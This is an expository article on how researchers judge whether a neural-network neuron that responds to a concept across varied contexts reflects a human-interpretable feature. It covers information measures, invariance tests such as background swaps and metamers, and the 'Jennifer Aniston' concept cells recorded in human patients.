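# Whether a neuron that responds to a concept across varied contexts is evidence of a human-interpretable feature

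## What does it mean to say that a neuron detects a concept?

An artificial neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights, which a training procedure adjusts automatically. Nobody writes the rules an image network uses to tell a dog from a cat. Interpretability research tries to work out what happens inside a trained network. Researchers have repeatedly found that some of a network's computing elements respond to things people have words for. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, trace this finding to work by Hinton in 1986. By the mid-2010s, researchers who inspected text networks by hand had found elements that tracked quotation marks, brackets and the length of a line.

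InceptionV1 is a network that classifies photographs. *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) describes a unit in it that responds to dog heads whichever way the dog is facing. Saying that the network contains a "dog head" feature and uses it to recognise dogs makes several claims, and the unit's response to dogs in many settings does not support them all equally.

A neuron, or unit, is one computing element of a neural network. It multiplies each incoming number by a weight, adds up the products and passes the sum through a simple function, which in many networks replaces negative sums with zero. The result is the neuron's activation for that input. Neurons are arranged in layers, and each layer takes the previous layer's activations as input. In convolutional image networks, "neuron" means a channel, which is the same unit applied at every position in the image. A neuron "fires"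 when its activation exceeds a threshold that the researcher chooses.

A layer of 500 neurons turns each input into 500 activations, which one can treat as the coordinates of a point in 500-dimensional space. A direction in that space is a weighted combination of neurons, and a point's position along it is a number much like an activation. A single neuron is the special case where the direction runs along one axis.

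Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) argue in *Toy Models of Superposition* that a layer's axes can be special because the simple function at the end of each neuron acts on each axis separately, which can encourage features to line up with the axes during training. Word embeddings, the lists of numbers that language models use for words, have no such step. One could scramble their coordinates and undo the scrambling in the next set of weights without changing what the model computes. Elhage and colleagues therefore use the word "neuron" mostly for layers whose axes are special, since elsewhere it makes no sense to ask whether a single coordinate is interpretable.

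### Two meanings of "feature"

A feature can mean a property of the input that people can name. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) defines a feature as a human-interpretable input property that the model's activations encode, and gives "animal", "pet" and "has four legs" as features a model might extract from the word "dog". A feature can also mean a variable the network computes with, whether or not anyone has a name for it. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024) calls the notion of a feature "central yet elusive" and uses the word for the basic units of a network's representation, which cannot be split into simpler ones.

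The variables a network uses may not match the properties people can name. Elhage and colleagues hesitate to define features as human-understandable concepts because AlphaFold, a network that predicts how proteins fold, might rely on some chemical structure that people do not understand at first. They lean towards defining a feature as any property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron, and admit that this is slightly circular. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, define a feature as a subspace of the network's internal representation. They treat whether it means anything to people as an empirical question that needs its own evidence.

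A human-interpretable feature, in the full sense, is a variable that the network computes with and that corresponds to a property people can name. If a neuron fires for dogs in snow, in kitchens and in cartoons, that is evidence that its activation correlates with such a property. It is harder to tell whether it is also evidence that the network computes with that variable.

*Artificial Neural Nets and the Representation of Human Concepts* (Freiesleben, 2023) turns the two senses into two conditions. A part of a model represents a concept if it activates for instances of the concept, and if removing or manipulating it takes away or changes the concept's role in the model's predictions. For example, a unit for addition would have to be active whenever the network adds, and removing the unit would have to make the network lose the ability to add. Freiesleben thinks networks probably learn some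 human concepts alongside non-human ones, but sees only very weak evidence that single units hold them. Olah and colleagues came to nearly the opposite view after what they describe as thousands of hours of studying individual neurons. They concede that people in this dispute lack clear language for separating "a texture detector highly correlated with an object" from an object detector.

### Sensitivity, specificity and invariance

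Neuroscientists have the same problem with living neurons, and *Clarifying the conceptual dimensions of representation in neuroscience* (Pohl, Walker and colleagues, 2026) offers some terms for describing it. The paper uses *s* for the property of interest, *n* for the other properties of the situation and *r* for the response. Here *s* is the concept (such as whether a dog is present), *n* is the context and *r* is the neuron's activation. The paper's example is a brain response that seems to track the ripeness of apples but may only track their colour.

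The measures rest on two quantities from information theory, entropy and mutual information. Entropy, H(s) = −Σ p log p, is the amount of uncertainty about a variable *s*, where the sum runs over the probabilities of its possible values. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit, a coin that lands heads 90% of the time has 0.47 bits, and a coin with two heads has 0. H(s|r) is the average uncertainty about *s* that remains once one knows *r*. Mutual information, I(s;r) = H(s) − H(s|r), is how much learning the response *r* reduces uncertainty about the concept *s*, on average. It is symmetric, so I(s;r) = I(r;s), and it is zero when the response and the concept are independent.

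From these, Pohl and colleagues build three measures, each running from 0 to 1:

- Sensitivity is I(s;r)/H(s), the share of the uncertainty about the concept that the response removes. At 1, one can tell from the activation, without error, whether there is a dog.
- Specificity is I(s;r)/H(r), the share of the response's variation that the concept accounts for.
- Invariance is 1 − I(n;r|s)/H(r|s). Among inputs that are alike with respect to the concept, the response may still vary. The fraction in the formula is the share of that leftover variation that context explains, and invariance is whatever remains.

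Sensitivity and specificity share a numerator and are easy to confuse. Suppose half of all pictures show a dog, half of the dog pictures are taken at dusk, and a neuron's activation is 10 for a dog in daylight, 5 for a dog at dusk and 0 otherwise. You can always tell from the activation whether there is a dog, so sensitivity is 1. But when there is a dog, the activation also varies with the light. Its entropy is 1.5 bits, and only 1 bit of that is information about whether there is a dog, so specificity is 1/1.5, or about 0.67.

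High sensitivity alone is easy to achieve. Processing can't add information about the input, so the raw pixels carry at least as much information about a dog in the image as any later layer does. Pohl and colleagues point out that later stages, at least in the brain's perceptual systems, tend to be more specific to complex properties and more invariant to simple ones.

### A grass neuron that passes for a dog neuron

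Suppose that in a set of 1,000 images, 450 show a dog on grass, 50 show a dog elsewhere, 50 show grass with no dog, and 450 show neither. Grass and a dog are then either both present or both absent in 90% of the images. Suppose also that a neuron fires whenever there is grass, whether or not there is a dog.

Before we observe the neuron, the uncertainty about whether an image contains a dog is 1 bit. The chance of a dog is 90% if the neuron fires and 10% if it doesn't. Either way, 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the mutual information is 0.53 bits. The neuron fires on half the images, so H(r) is also 1 bit. Sensitivity and specificity are therefore both 0.53, which is fairly high given that the neuron does not respond to dogs themselves.

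Measuring invariance shows that the neuron responds to grass rather than dogs. Its response varies by 0.47 bits among the dog images and by the same amount among the images without dogs. Grass explains all of this variation, so invariance is 1 − 0.47/0.47 = 0. Sensitivity with grass held fixed, which Pohl and colleagues write as I(s;r|n)/H(s|n), is also 0, because once we know whether an image contains grass, the neuron's response adds no information about whether it contains a dog.

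The invariance ratio is undefined for a perfect dog neuron. The concept fully determines the neuron's response, so H(r|s) is zero and the ratio is zero divided by zero. It is sensible to count this case as invariant, since there is no leftover variation for context to explain. The daylight-and-dusk neuron, by contrast, scores 0 for invariance to light because light explains all of its leftover variation, even though its response of 5 is easy to distinguish from 0. If a researcher sets the firing threshold at 1 and records only whether the neuron fires, the leftover variation disappears and the same neuron counts as invariant. So a claim of invariance needs to state whether it concerns the activation or only whether the neuron fires.

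These numbers can show that the neuron responds to grass only if someone has recorded where the grass is. Pohl and colleagues illustrate the problem with apples. If all the apples in an experiment turn red as they ripen, a response to colour looks like a response to ripeness. The remedy is to include a variety that can be green when ripe.

Research on artificial networks often uses simpler measures. Precision is the share of inputs activating a unit that contain the concept, and recall is the share of inputs containing the concept that activate the unit. The grass neuron fires on 500 images, 450 of which contain dogs, and there are 500 dog images in total, so its precision and recall for dogs are both 90%. On a set with equal numbers of images with and without dogs, where half of each group contains grass, both would fall to 50%, which is no better than chance.

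Precision and what Pohl and colleagues call sensitivity both concern how well one can infer the concept from the neuron's response. Recall and what they call specificity concern the reverse inference, from the concept to the response. The match is loose because the information measures also count inputs on which the neuron stays silent. The terms are easy to confuse, since "sensitivity" in medical testing means the true positive rate, which is recall. Papers on sparse autoencoders (second networks that rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary) use the word that way too. Pohl and colleagues warn that their own terms are mathematically quite different.

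Precision also depends heavily on how rare the concept is. If 100 images in 10,000 show a dog, and a neuron fires for all of those and for 1% of the other 9,900, its recall is perfect but its precision is about 50%.

### Whether the network uses the response

Imagine two neurons with identical activations on every possible image. The first feeds into the next layer, but the second has outgoing weights of zero, so the network uses only the first in later computation. Both neurons still have the same sensitivity, specificity, invariance, precision and recall.

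Pohl and colleagues call the missing property functionality, meaning that later processing gets its information about the concept from this response. They argue that correlations cannot establish functionality because it is a causal property. For example, activity might spill over into a brain area that plays no part in judging apples, and that area would still correlate with both the ripeness of the apple and the decision to eat it. Convincing evidence comes from changing the response without changing the stimulus. In a 1990 experiment they cite, Salzman, Britten and Newsome electrically stimulated monkeys' neurons that respond most to one direction of motion, and the monkeys' reports of what they saw shifted towards that direction. Such interventions are far easier in an artificial network, where a researcher can set a neuron's activation to zero (ablation) or increase it (steering).

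Joshi and colleagues make the same point as a rule about evidence. If certain activations in a layer predict that a language model will refuse a request, researchers may say that refusal is decodable from that layer, but not that the layer computes refusal. If changing the activations changes how often the model refuses, they may say that the intervention works under the conditions tested, but not that they have found *the* refusal mechanism. A neuron's response to a concept, however varied the contexts, is still only evidence that the concept is decodable from the neuron.

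### Neurons with several meanings

Many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated concepts. Olah and colleagues describe a neuron in InceptionV1 that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. To check whether these shared some subtle visual property, they computed images that made the neuron fire as strongly as possible. The images showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car fronts, with no common element. He, Achterberg and colleagues (2024) link polysemanticity to what neuroscientists call mixed selectivity.

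The leading explanation is superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons by storing them along overlapping directions. A space of *n* dimensions has room for only *n* directions at exact right angles, but the number that can be nearly at right angles grows exponentially with *n*. The overlap causes interference, so when one feature is present, readings along the other directions shift a little. The interference is small when features are sparse, meaning that each is absent from most inputs, because few are then present together.

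Elhage and colleagues showed the effect in a very small network that had to pass five features through two dimensions. When the features were often present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the other three. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Neighbours in a pentagon are 72 degrees apart, so each feature also shows up at 0.31 of its strength along each neighbour's direction. If the two dimensions were neurons, and one feature lay exactly along the first, that neuron would respond fully to that feature and at about a third of the strength to two others.

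Polysemantic neurons do not by themselves prove superposition. *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity* distinguishes polysemanticity, which is an observation, from superposition, which is one explanation for it. Two features can lie along the diagonals of a two-neuron layer, so that both neurons respond to both features even though the layer has as many dimensions as features. Barez and colleagues still treat superposition in large language models as a hypothesis.

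Whatever the cause, a polysemantic neuron is a poor unit of meaning. Someone who tested the cat-and-car neuron only on cat faces, against a hundred different backgrounds, could find excellent recall and no effect of background, but would need to include cars to discover that it responds to them too. Its connections are also hard to interpret. Olah and colleagues note that if a neuron with five meanings feeds another with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 connections that nobody can consider separately. The problem may also be the choice of individual neurons as the unit, since a network can represent cat faces well along a direction spread over many neurons even if no single neuron has decent precision for them.

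## How do researchers test whether a neuron ignores background and context?

To test whether a neuron ignores context, a researcher keeps the concept fixed, changes something else in the input and checks whether the activation changes. Weaker tests rely on the variety already in a collection of photographs or texts. In stronger tests, the researcher builds the inputs, or an algorithm searches for inputs that would refute the description of the neuron.

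### Reading the inputs that activate a neuron most

The quickest check is to run many inputs through the network and look at the ones with the highest activations. If the top nine images all show dogs, "dog" is a reasonable first guess, though the neuron may instead respond to something that often appears with dogs in the collection. The invented grass neuron from the previous section had a precision of 90% for dogs, so nine images drawn at random from those that activate it would all show dogs nearly 40% of the time. The top images also don't show which dogs the neuron misses or which inputs activate it only moderately.

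Le, Ranzato and colleagues used this check in an early search for neurons that detect faces (*Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, 2011). They trained a nine-layer network with a billion connections on 10 million unlabelled frames, each from a different YouTube video. The network was an autoencoder, which means it learned by reconstructing its input.

To find a face neuron, one team of researchers assembled 37,000 test images, 13,026 of them faces. For each neuron, they tried 20 evenly spaced thresholds between its lowest and highest activation and kept the one that best separated faces from everything else. The best neuron classified 81.7% of the images correctly. Answering "no face" every time would be correct for 64.8%, so the neuron roughly halves the errors, from about 13,000 to about 6,800. Using the same procedure, they found a cat-face neuron with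 74.8% accuracy and a human-body neuron with 76.7%.

These figures slightly overstate the neuron's accuracy, because Le and colleagues chose the neuron and the threshold on the same images they used to report accuracy. Their controls give some idea of the size of this effect. The best neuron in an untrained copy of the network, with random weights, reached 67.0%. The best of 100,000 simple filters, each a patch of a training image to compare with the test image, reached 74%. When they retrained the network without the images in which a face-detection program had found a face, the best neuron's accuracy fell to 72.5%, so the original neuron's accuracy depended partly on the faces in its training data. All the test faces came from one collection of photographs and all the distractors from another, so a neuron could also gain accuracy from any consistent difference between the two, such as how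 tightly the photographs frame their subject.

Le and colleagues also looked at the 48 test images that activated the face neuron most, and took them as confirmation that it had learned the concept. This kind of evidence can mislead, because the top images also depend on what is in the test set. The top images for their human-body neuron, for example, were black and white only because the test set was.

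### Shifting, scaling and rotating

In a graded test, researchers take an input that activates the neuron and change it by known amounts. Le and colleagues shifted and resized 10 face images, and used 10 separate sequences of faces turning away from the camera. They plotted the neuron's average response against the size of the change. According to slides from their 2012 talk, they shifted faces by up to 20 pixels in a 200-pixel image, scaled them from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original size, and tested rotations of up to 90 degrees. They concluded that the neuron was robust to all three kinds of change.

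This makes it unlikely that the neuron responds to one fixed arrangement of pixels. But ten faces is a small sample. A neuron that failed on a quarter of all faces would still respond to all ten about 6% of the time. Averaging the responses can also hide failures on individual faces. Shifting or shrinking a whole photograph changes the background along with the face, so the test can't separate the neuron's response to the face from its response to the background.

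Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, had already turned the graded test into a score for a single neuron. They calculate it as follows:

1. Choose a threshold *t* so that the neuron fires on about 1% of random inputs. Some neurons signal with low values instead of high ones, in which case the sign is flipped first.
2. The global firing rate, G, is the share of random inputs on which the neuron fires. The choice of threshold makes it about 0.01.
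3. Collect the inputs that activate the neuron most strongly, and make transformed copies of each over a limited range, such as rotations of less than 15 degrees.
4. The local firing rate, L, is the share of these copies on which the neuron still fires.
5. The invariance score is S = L/G.

Suppose we show a neuron 10,000 random images and set the threshold so that it fires on 100 of them, giving G = 0.01. We take the 20 images with the highest activations and rotate each by ten different angles, which makes 200 copies. If the neuron fires on 120 of the copies, L = 0.6 and S = L/G = 60. A neuron with the same G that fires on only 30 copies has L = 0.15 and S = 15. With G fixed at 0.01, the highest possible score is 100.

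Dividing by G prevents a neuron from scoring well by firing at everything. If we lowered the threshold until the neuron fired on every image, L would be a perfect 1, but G would also be 1, so S would fall to 1. A neuron whose firing was unrelated to the original image would also score about 1.

Goodfellow and colleagues applied the score to gratings and natural video. Gratings are computer-drawn patterns of parallel stripes whose position, angle and spacing the researcher sets exactly. For video, the "transformed copies" of a frame were the frames just before and after it. In the second layer of one network, the score was 95.3 for gratings with shifted stripes but only 19.3 for video of objects rotating in depth, so the units fired on roughly 95% of the shifted gratings and 19% of the neighbouring video frames. A claim that a layer is "invariant" is therefore not very informative unless it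 specifies the transformation and the kind of image.

The score also doesn't depend on which concept a neuron responds to. It measures only whether the neuron keeps firing while the input changes slightly. The video test used five frames on either side at 60 frames a second, which is less than a tenth of a second in each direction. If a dog runs across a lawn, the lawn is still there a tenth of a second later, so a neuron that responds to the grass rather than the dog would pass. Goodfellow and colleagues tried to match their units to the object categories in a standard image collection, but none of their networks gave good results. Their units could be measurably invariant without being invariant detectors of any of those objects.

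### Swapping the background

Separating the effect of an object from that of its background requires images in which the two vary independently. In *Noise or Signal* (2020), Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues built such a set from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They sorted images into nine broad classes, such as dog, bird and insect, and cut out the main object in each image. Some versions show the object alone on a black background, and some show only the original background. Others paste the object onto a background from a random image of the same class, from a random class, or from a fixed wrong class.

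The same-class version is a control, because cutting and pasting leaves rough edges and odd lighting that could lower a network's accuracy even if it ignored backgrounds. ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier, correctly classified 96.2% of the original images, 82.3% of those with a new background from the same class and 76.3% of those with a background from a random class. Both pasted versions share the editing damage, so only the 6-point gap between them measures reliance on a background of the right class. The 20-point drop from the original images to the random-class version also includes the effect of the editing. For the networks that Xiao and colleagues trained on the nine classes, the gap between the two pasted versions was 13 to 22 points. Networks trained on backgrounds alone, with no object visible, reached 40 to 50% accuracy on the original images, where guessing would give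 11%.

Random backgrounds also understate how much a background can mislead a classifier. For 87.5% of the objects, Xiao and colleagues found at least one background that made the classifier assign the object to the background's class. Some insect backgrounds led a network to classify up to 52% of non-insect objects as insects.

These experiments measure the accuracy of the network's final answer, which depends on many neurons. A network could often misclassify dogs on unusual backgrounds even if one of its neurons detected them perfectly, because later layers also use information about the background. It could also still classify dogs correctly when a particular neuron stopped responding, because other neurons compensated.

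Researchers can apply the same design to one neuron by recording its activation instead of the predicted class. At a minimum, they need images with both the dog and the grass, only the dog, only the grass, and neither. The table gives invented average activations for three neurons.

| Image | Dog neuron | Grass neuron | Dog-on-grass neuron |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dog on grass | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Dog on another background | 10 | 0 | 2 |
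| Grass without a dog | 0 | 10 | 2 |
| Neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Dogs and grass mostly appear together in ordinary photographs, so the first and last rows dominate and the three neurons look almost the same. The middle rows show how they differ. The third neuron responds only when a dog and grass are both present. A researcher who tested it only with dogs on new backgrounds might conclude that it detects dogs poorly, when it is a good detector of dogs and grass together.

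For a single convolutional neuron, it is better to measure activation at the positions that cover the object than to take the highest activation anywhere in the image, which could be a response to the background. Neurons in later layers respond to large regions, so they will take in some background even at those positions. The test set also needs images with a pasted object other than a dog, such as a cat cut out in the same way, because the neuron might be responding to the edges of the cut.

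It is hard to remove an object completely from an image. One of Xiao and colleagues' versions blacks out the object along its outline, so a dog leaves a black silhouette that could still activate a neuron that responds to dog-shaped outlines. Another version avoids this problem by covering the object's whole rectangle with tiles of background. In *Time for a Background Check!* (2020), Sehwag, Oak and colleagues masked objects and swapped backgrounds to test 32 networks. They point out that labels can be incomplete. If some of the ants in a picture are unlabeled, the "background only" version may still contain ants.

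The replacement background also affects the result. On one set of photographs, Sehwag and colleagues found that accuracy dropped from 95% to 75% when the new background was plain white, and to 46% when it was a texture. Neither drop isolates the effect of removing the original background. *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), a recent study of object recognition, therefore uses three backgrounds for its object-only images: black, white and random noise in which coarse patterns are stronger than fine ones. The study tests whole networks, but researchers could use the same images to test a single neuron. If the neuron kept its activation on all three backgrounds, it would be a much better candidate for a neuron that ignores background than if it did so only on white.

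### Drawn images, other media and sentence pairs

Photographs limit researchers to what photographers captured. A program that renders stimuli from scratch can change the angle or colour of a shape without changing any other property, although the resulting images are less realistic. Goodfellow and colleagues' gratings are the simplest case, and later researchers drew artificial curves to test curve-detecting neurons. Goodfellow and colleagues found that gratings and video gave similar scores for shifts but agreed less well for rotation. They attributed this to filming the rotations with a hand-held camera, which also introduced other kinds of movement.

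Researchers can make a bigger change by presenting the concept in another medium. A photograph of a dog, a line drawing of a dog and the written word "dog" share almost no pixels, colours or textures, so fur or grass can't explain why a neuron fires for all three. Pohl and colleagues count this kind of invariance as strong evidence for a representation. Some neurons in CLIP, a network trained on images and their captions, respond this way. The test does not show how broad the concept is, because a neuron for pets, or for anything to do with walks in the park, could also respond to all three. To detect that, researchers would have to test the neuron on related things such as cats, leads and park benches.

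Researchers can run a similar test on text by translating it. If a neuron in a language model responds to a discussion of dogs in English, Finnish and Korean, it isn't responding to the letters d-o-g. For a neuron that supposedly detects German, the language is the concept and the subject matter is the context, so the test needs German recipes, contracts and poetry, along with the same texts in Dutch.

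Text allows a cleaner comparison than images do, because a researcher can change one word and leave everything else alone. "The dog slept by the door" and "The cat slept by the door" differ only in the animal named, so any difference in activation must come from that word. However, the neuron may be responding to the word's spelling or how common it is, rather than to the concept. Testing "hound", "puppy" and "terrier" in the same sentence helps rule out these explanations, as does testing sentences that describe a dog without naming one.

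The opposite kind of pair keeps the word and changes its meaning, as in "the dog's bark" and "the tree's bark". If the neuron fires equally on "bark" in both, it is responding to the word rather than its meaning. The clue to the meaning has to come before "bark", because most language models process text from left to right and the activation at "bark" can't depend on later words. Writing hundreds of such pairs by hand is slow, so researchers now often have a language model write them.

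### Searching for inputs instead of choosing them

All these tests have the weakness that someone must think of the change in advance. Cadena, Weis and colleagues (2018), in *Diverse feature visualizations reveal invariances in early layers of deep neural networks*, make this objection to Goodfellow and colleagues' score, which can measure invariance to rotation but can't discover an invariance that nobody has suggested.

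Researchers can instead compute the image that activates the neuron most by adjusting the pixels step by step, as Olah and colleagues did for the cat-and-car neuron and Le and colleagues did for their face neuron. But a single best image doesn't show how much the image can change while the neuron still responds strongly. Cadena and colleagues give the example of two types of cell in the brain's visual cortex. Both respond to stripes at one angle, but a simple cell responds only when the stripes are in one position, while a complex cell responds almost wherever they fall. In a realistic model of a complex cell, the activation stays above 80% of its maximum at every position but is very slightly higher at one. A search for the best image finds that position, which makes the complex cell look the same as a simple cell.

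Their solution is to compute a batch of images together and to reward them for being different. Where *a*(*x*) is the neuron's activation on image *x*, the method maximises

Σ *a*(*xᵢ*) + α Σ log P(*xᵢ*) + λ min *d*(*xᵢ*, *xⱼ*)

The first term measures how strongly each image activates the neuron, and the second measures how natural the images look, using a separate model of photographs. The third is the distance between the two most similar images in the batch, based on the previous layer's activations. Using the smallest distance instead of the average stops the images from gathering in two far-apart clumps. The constant λ sets the weight given to diversity. Cadena and colleagues raise it as far as they can while keeping the average activation above 90% of the maximum.

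The researchers applied this method to all 256 units in one layer of VGG-19, an image classifier. For every unit, the smallest distance was at least twice that found by a search that did not reward diversity, and for some units it was up to a hundred times as large. This did not happen for units in a copy of the network with random weights, so the tolerance came from training. One unit responded to a dark grid on a brighter background, regardless of the lines' position or angle. "Grid texture" describes this unit better than a label based on any single image would have.

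Tausani, Muratore and colleagues (2025), in *Stretching Beyond the Obvious*, push the search further. Their method, Stretch-and-Squeeze, begins by finding an image *x*\* that strongly activates a chosen unit. It then searches for images *x* with two goals at once:

- make *x* as different as possible from *x*\* at some earlier stage of the network, which can be the pixels themselves;
- keep |*a*(*x*) − *a*(*x*\*)|, the change in the unit's activation, as small as possible.

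The two goals conflict, so the method favours images that no other candidate beats on both. The method needs only activations, not the network's weights, so neuroscientists could use it on living neurons.

For most experiments, Tausani and colleagues chose output units of ResNet-50, which training had already assigned to classes such as "cup". When the search measured difference in pixels, it mainly changed brightness and contrast. When it measured difference at a middle layer, it changed texture, and at a late layer, it changed pose. The pixel search found images that were further from the original than those made by ordinary shifts, scalings and rotations, and that preserved the unit's response better. The response still fell by an average of 34% in one set of 77 units. A researcher who set the firing threshold at 80% of the maximum response would not count most of these cases as invariance.

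The images found by such a search may no longer contain the concept, so Tausani and colleagues asked 25 people to classify them by choosing from 12 options. The images became easier to recognise when the search worked on deeper layers of an ordinary ResNet-50, but harder when it worked on deeper layers of a version trained to resist tiny, deliberately misleading changes to its input.

### Inputs that a network treats alike and people do not

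Two lights that have different mixtures of wavelengths but look the same colour to a person are called metamers. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, computed the equivalent for artificial networks. They recorded every activation at one stage of a network for a natural image, then adjusted random noise until it produced nearly the same activations at that stage. In a network where each stage depends only on the one before, all later stages must then match too, including the final answer. Earlier stages need not match, so the new image can differ from the original in any way that the network discards before the chosen stage.

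If a network discards only what people also ignore, people should be able to recognise its metamers, which are images or sounds generated to produce nearly the same activations as an original at a chosen stage of the network. Feather and colleagues tested metamers from ten image networks by asking participants to sort them into 16 categories. People recognised metamers from early stages well. They were close to chance on those from the latest stages, many of which looked like noise, although the networks classified these metamers as reliably as the original photographs. The same pattern appeared in two speech-recognition networks and in networks trained without labels.

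People could fail to recognise a metamer because its activations match the original's poorly, so Feather and colleagues kept only metamers whose activations were far closer to the original's than those of random pairs of natural images are to each other. Among the metamers they kept, the closeness of the match did not predict which ones people could recognise. Other networks often failed on the same metamers as people did, which suggests that much of what a network ignores is specific to that network and not something the task requires it to ignore.

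Suppose a neuron in a late stage fires for dogs on every background anyone has tried. A metamer of a dog photograph, computed to match the activations of that whole stage, must make the neuron fire at nearly the same strength, yet people may see only noise in it. The neuron can therefore have high precision on photographs but low precision over all possible images.

The result refutes the claim that the neuron fires only when a person would see a dog. It suggests that the neuron computes some function that matches "dog" on natural images but differs from it on other inputs. The result does not refute the narrower claim that the neuron fires for dogs among ordinary photographs, because those photographs do not contain noise of this kind.

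### What a good test needs, and how to read a failure

A convincing test has to include contexts that break the usual correlation between a concept and its background, such as dogs indoors and lawns without dogs. It also has to include difficult inputs that lack the concept. By using random distractors, Le and colleagues showed that a neuron can separate faces from miscellaneous objects, but researchers should test a dog neuron against wolves and foxes, because a neuron that responds to fur in general could also separate dogs from teapots. They should set the activation threshold beforehand, using separate images. It also helps to compare the network with an untrained copy, since some tolerance, such as a convolutional network's tolerance to shifts, comes from the architecture alone.

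Researchers then need to state the range over which the result holds. Others can check the claim that a neuron "tolerates rotations of up to 90 degrees, on average over ten faces", but "recognises faces from any angle" goes well beyond that result. Researchers should also state whether the range describes average or worst-case contexts, because the two differed greatly in Xiao and colleagues' experiments. Pohl and colleagues add that every such measurement depends on the experimental setup. A constrained experiment can create a relationship that does not exist in natural conditions, or hide one that does.

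A failed test is harder to interpret than a passed one. The edit may have damaged the concept along with the context, which the same-class backgrounds are there to detect. The network may also divide the concept between neurons. Suppose one neuron fires for dogs facing left and another for dogs facing right. Each fails a test of invariance to pose, but a neuron in the next layer that adds them together passes. Goodfellow and colleagues allowed for this by scoring networks only on their most invariant units, the top 20% in one experiment. An excellent representation might use separate units for an object's identity, position and orientation, and the orientation units would be useless if they ignored rotation.

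The same division can occur between media. Pohl and colleagues note that a response to a concept in pictures but not in sound may mean that the brain represents the concept twice, once in each perceptual system. They add that a brain may represent something only when a task requires it. For instance, attention to colour or motion changes how strongly neurons respond to them. A language model could plausibly have a neuron that tracks the language of a text only where the language affects the next word, but this would need to be tested separately.

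If a neuron fires for a dog on a lawn but not for a dog in a kitchen, that is evidence against the claim that the neuron detects dogs on any background. It is much weaker evidence that the network has no such detector. Before concluding that, a researcher would have to test combinations of neurons, using prompts or tasks that make the concept relevant.

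## What did neurons that respond to one person in any picture show about the brain?

Neuroscientists argued from invariance long before anyone applied the argument to artificial networks. Around 1960, David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel found neurons in the visual cortex that respond to lines at one angle, and proposed that later stages combine these responses into more complex ones. In 1967, the Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski extended this idea to whole objects. He reasoned that people perceive faces and animals rather than edges, so the last stage should contain neurons that each stand for one familiar thing. Such neurons are popularly called "grandmother cells", after a story Jerry Lettvin told his students at MIT in which a surgeon removes the several thousand neurons that represent a patient's mother, and the patient loses the concept.

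Researchers then found neurons in monkeys that respond to faces, even when the face changes size or position. But these neurons typically fired for several faces, and their firing changed a lot when a face turned. A neuron for one's grandmother should fire for her from any side and in any clothes, and for nobody else. In *Invariant visual representation by single neurons in the human brain*, Quian Quiroga, Reddy and colleagues (2005) described neurons that seemed close to meeting this standard.

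### Recordings from eight patients

The eight patients had epilepsy that drugs could not control. Surgeons had implanted electrodes to find where the seizures began, and fine wires at the tips picked up the firing of nearby neurons. The wires reached the medial temporal lobe, a region important for memory that includes the hippocampus and the amygdala. Quian Quiroga and colleagues recorded 993 "units", of which 343 were single neurons and 650 were "multi-units", mixtures of neurons that the recording could not separate.

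In a first session, each patient saw about 94 pictures of famous people, landmarks, animals and objects, some chosen after an interview with the patient. If a picture made a unit respond, the researchers collected three to eight different views of the same person or thing. They showed these in a later session of about 89 pictures, presenting each picture six times for one second each time. A unit counted as responding to a picture if its median number of spikes was at least two and exceeded its average baseline by five standard deviations.

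By this standard, 132 units responded to at least one picture, and each responded to only 2.8% of the pictures on average. The researchers then scored how well each unit separated one subject, such as a person, from everything else. The score is the chance that a random picture of that subject produces more spikes than a random picture of something else, with ties counting as half, so perfect separation scores 1 and no separation scores 0.5. A unit counted as invariant if it scored higher for the subject than for each of 99 randomly chosen groups of pictures. Of the 132 units, 51 met this criterion: 38 for people, six for landmarks, five for animals and two for foods.

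The researchers tested a unit on views of a person only if it had already responded to a picture of that person, which raises its expected score. This effect is too small to explain the results. A unit that fired for one of seven views and was otherwise silent would score about 0.57, or 0.67 if there were only three views. The lowest score among the 51 units was 0.76, and the median was 0.94.

The best-known unit was a neuron in one patient's hippocampus. It fired for all seven photographs that showed the actress Jennifer Aniston alone and for none of the other 80 pictures, which gave it a perfect score of 1. Some of those other pictures showed Aniston with the actor Brad Pitt, which counted as pictures of something else, so the score applies only to Aniston on her own. If the concept is simply "Jennifer Aniston", Pitt is part of the context and the neuron was not invariant to him.

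A neuron in another patient fired for photographs of the actress Halle Berry, a drawing of her, and pictures of her dressed as Catwoman, but not for other people in the costume. It also fired for the words "Halle Berry", so it wasn't responding only to her face or clothing. A multi-unit in a third recording responded to both the Sydney Opera House and the Baha'i Temple, which the patient had mistaken for the Opera House. It also responded to the words "Sydney Opera" but not to "Eiffel Tower", so the buildings' similar shapes don't fully explain its responses.

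Responses to names were much rarer than these examples suggest. The researchers tested written names in 18 of the 21 sessions, and only eight of the 132 responsive units responded to both an individual and the matching name. Later recordings also tested spoken names, and *An extension of the localist representation theory* describes one neuron from these recordings that fired for three pictures of the television host Oprah Winfrey and for her written and spoken name. Neurons that respond to a person or thing across pictures and names are now called concept cells, and some artificial neurons in CLIP behave similarly.

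### How many other things would make the neuron fire?

The Aniston neuron's precision was 100% on 87 pictures, but the patient could recognise thousands of other people and things. Suppose a neuron responds to 50 of the 10,000 things a patient knows. The chance that it ignores 80 other things picked at random is 0.995⁸⁰, or about 67%, so most such neurons would look perfectly selective in an experiment of this size. The true chance is probably higher, because the test sessions showed the same people and objects in several views and so covered fewer than 80 other things.

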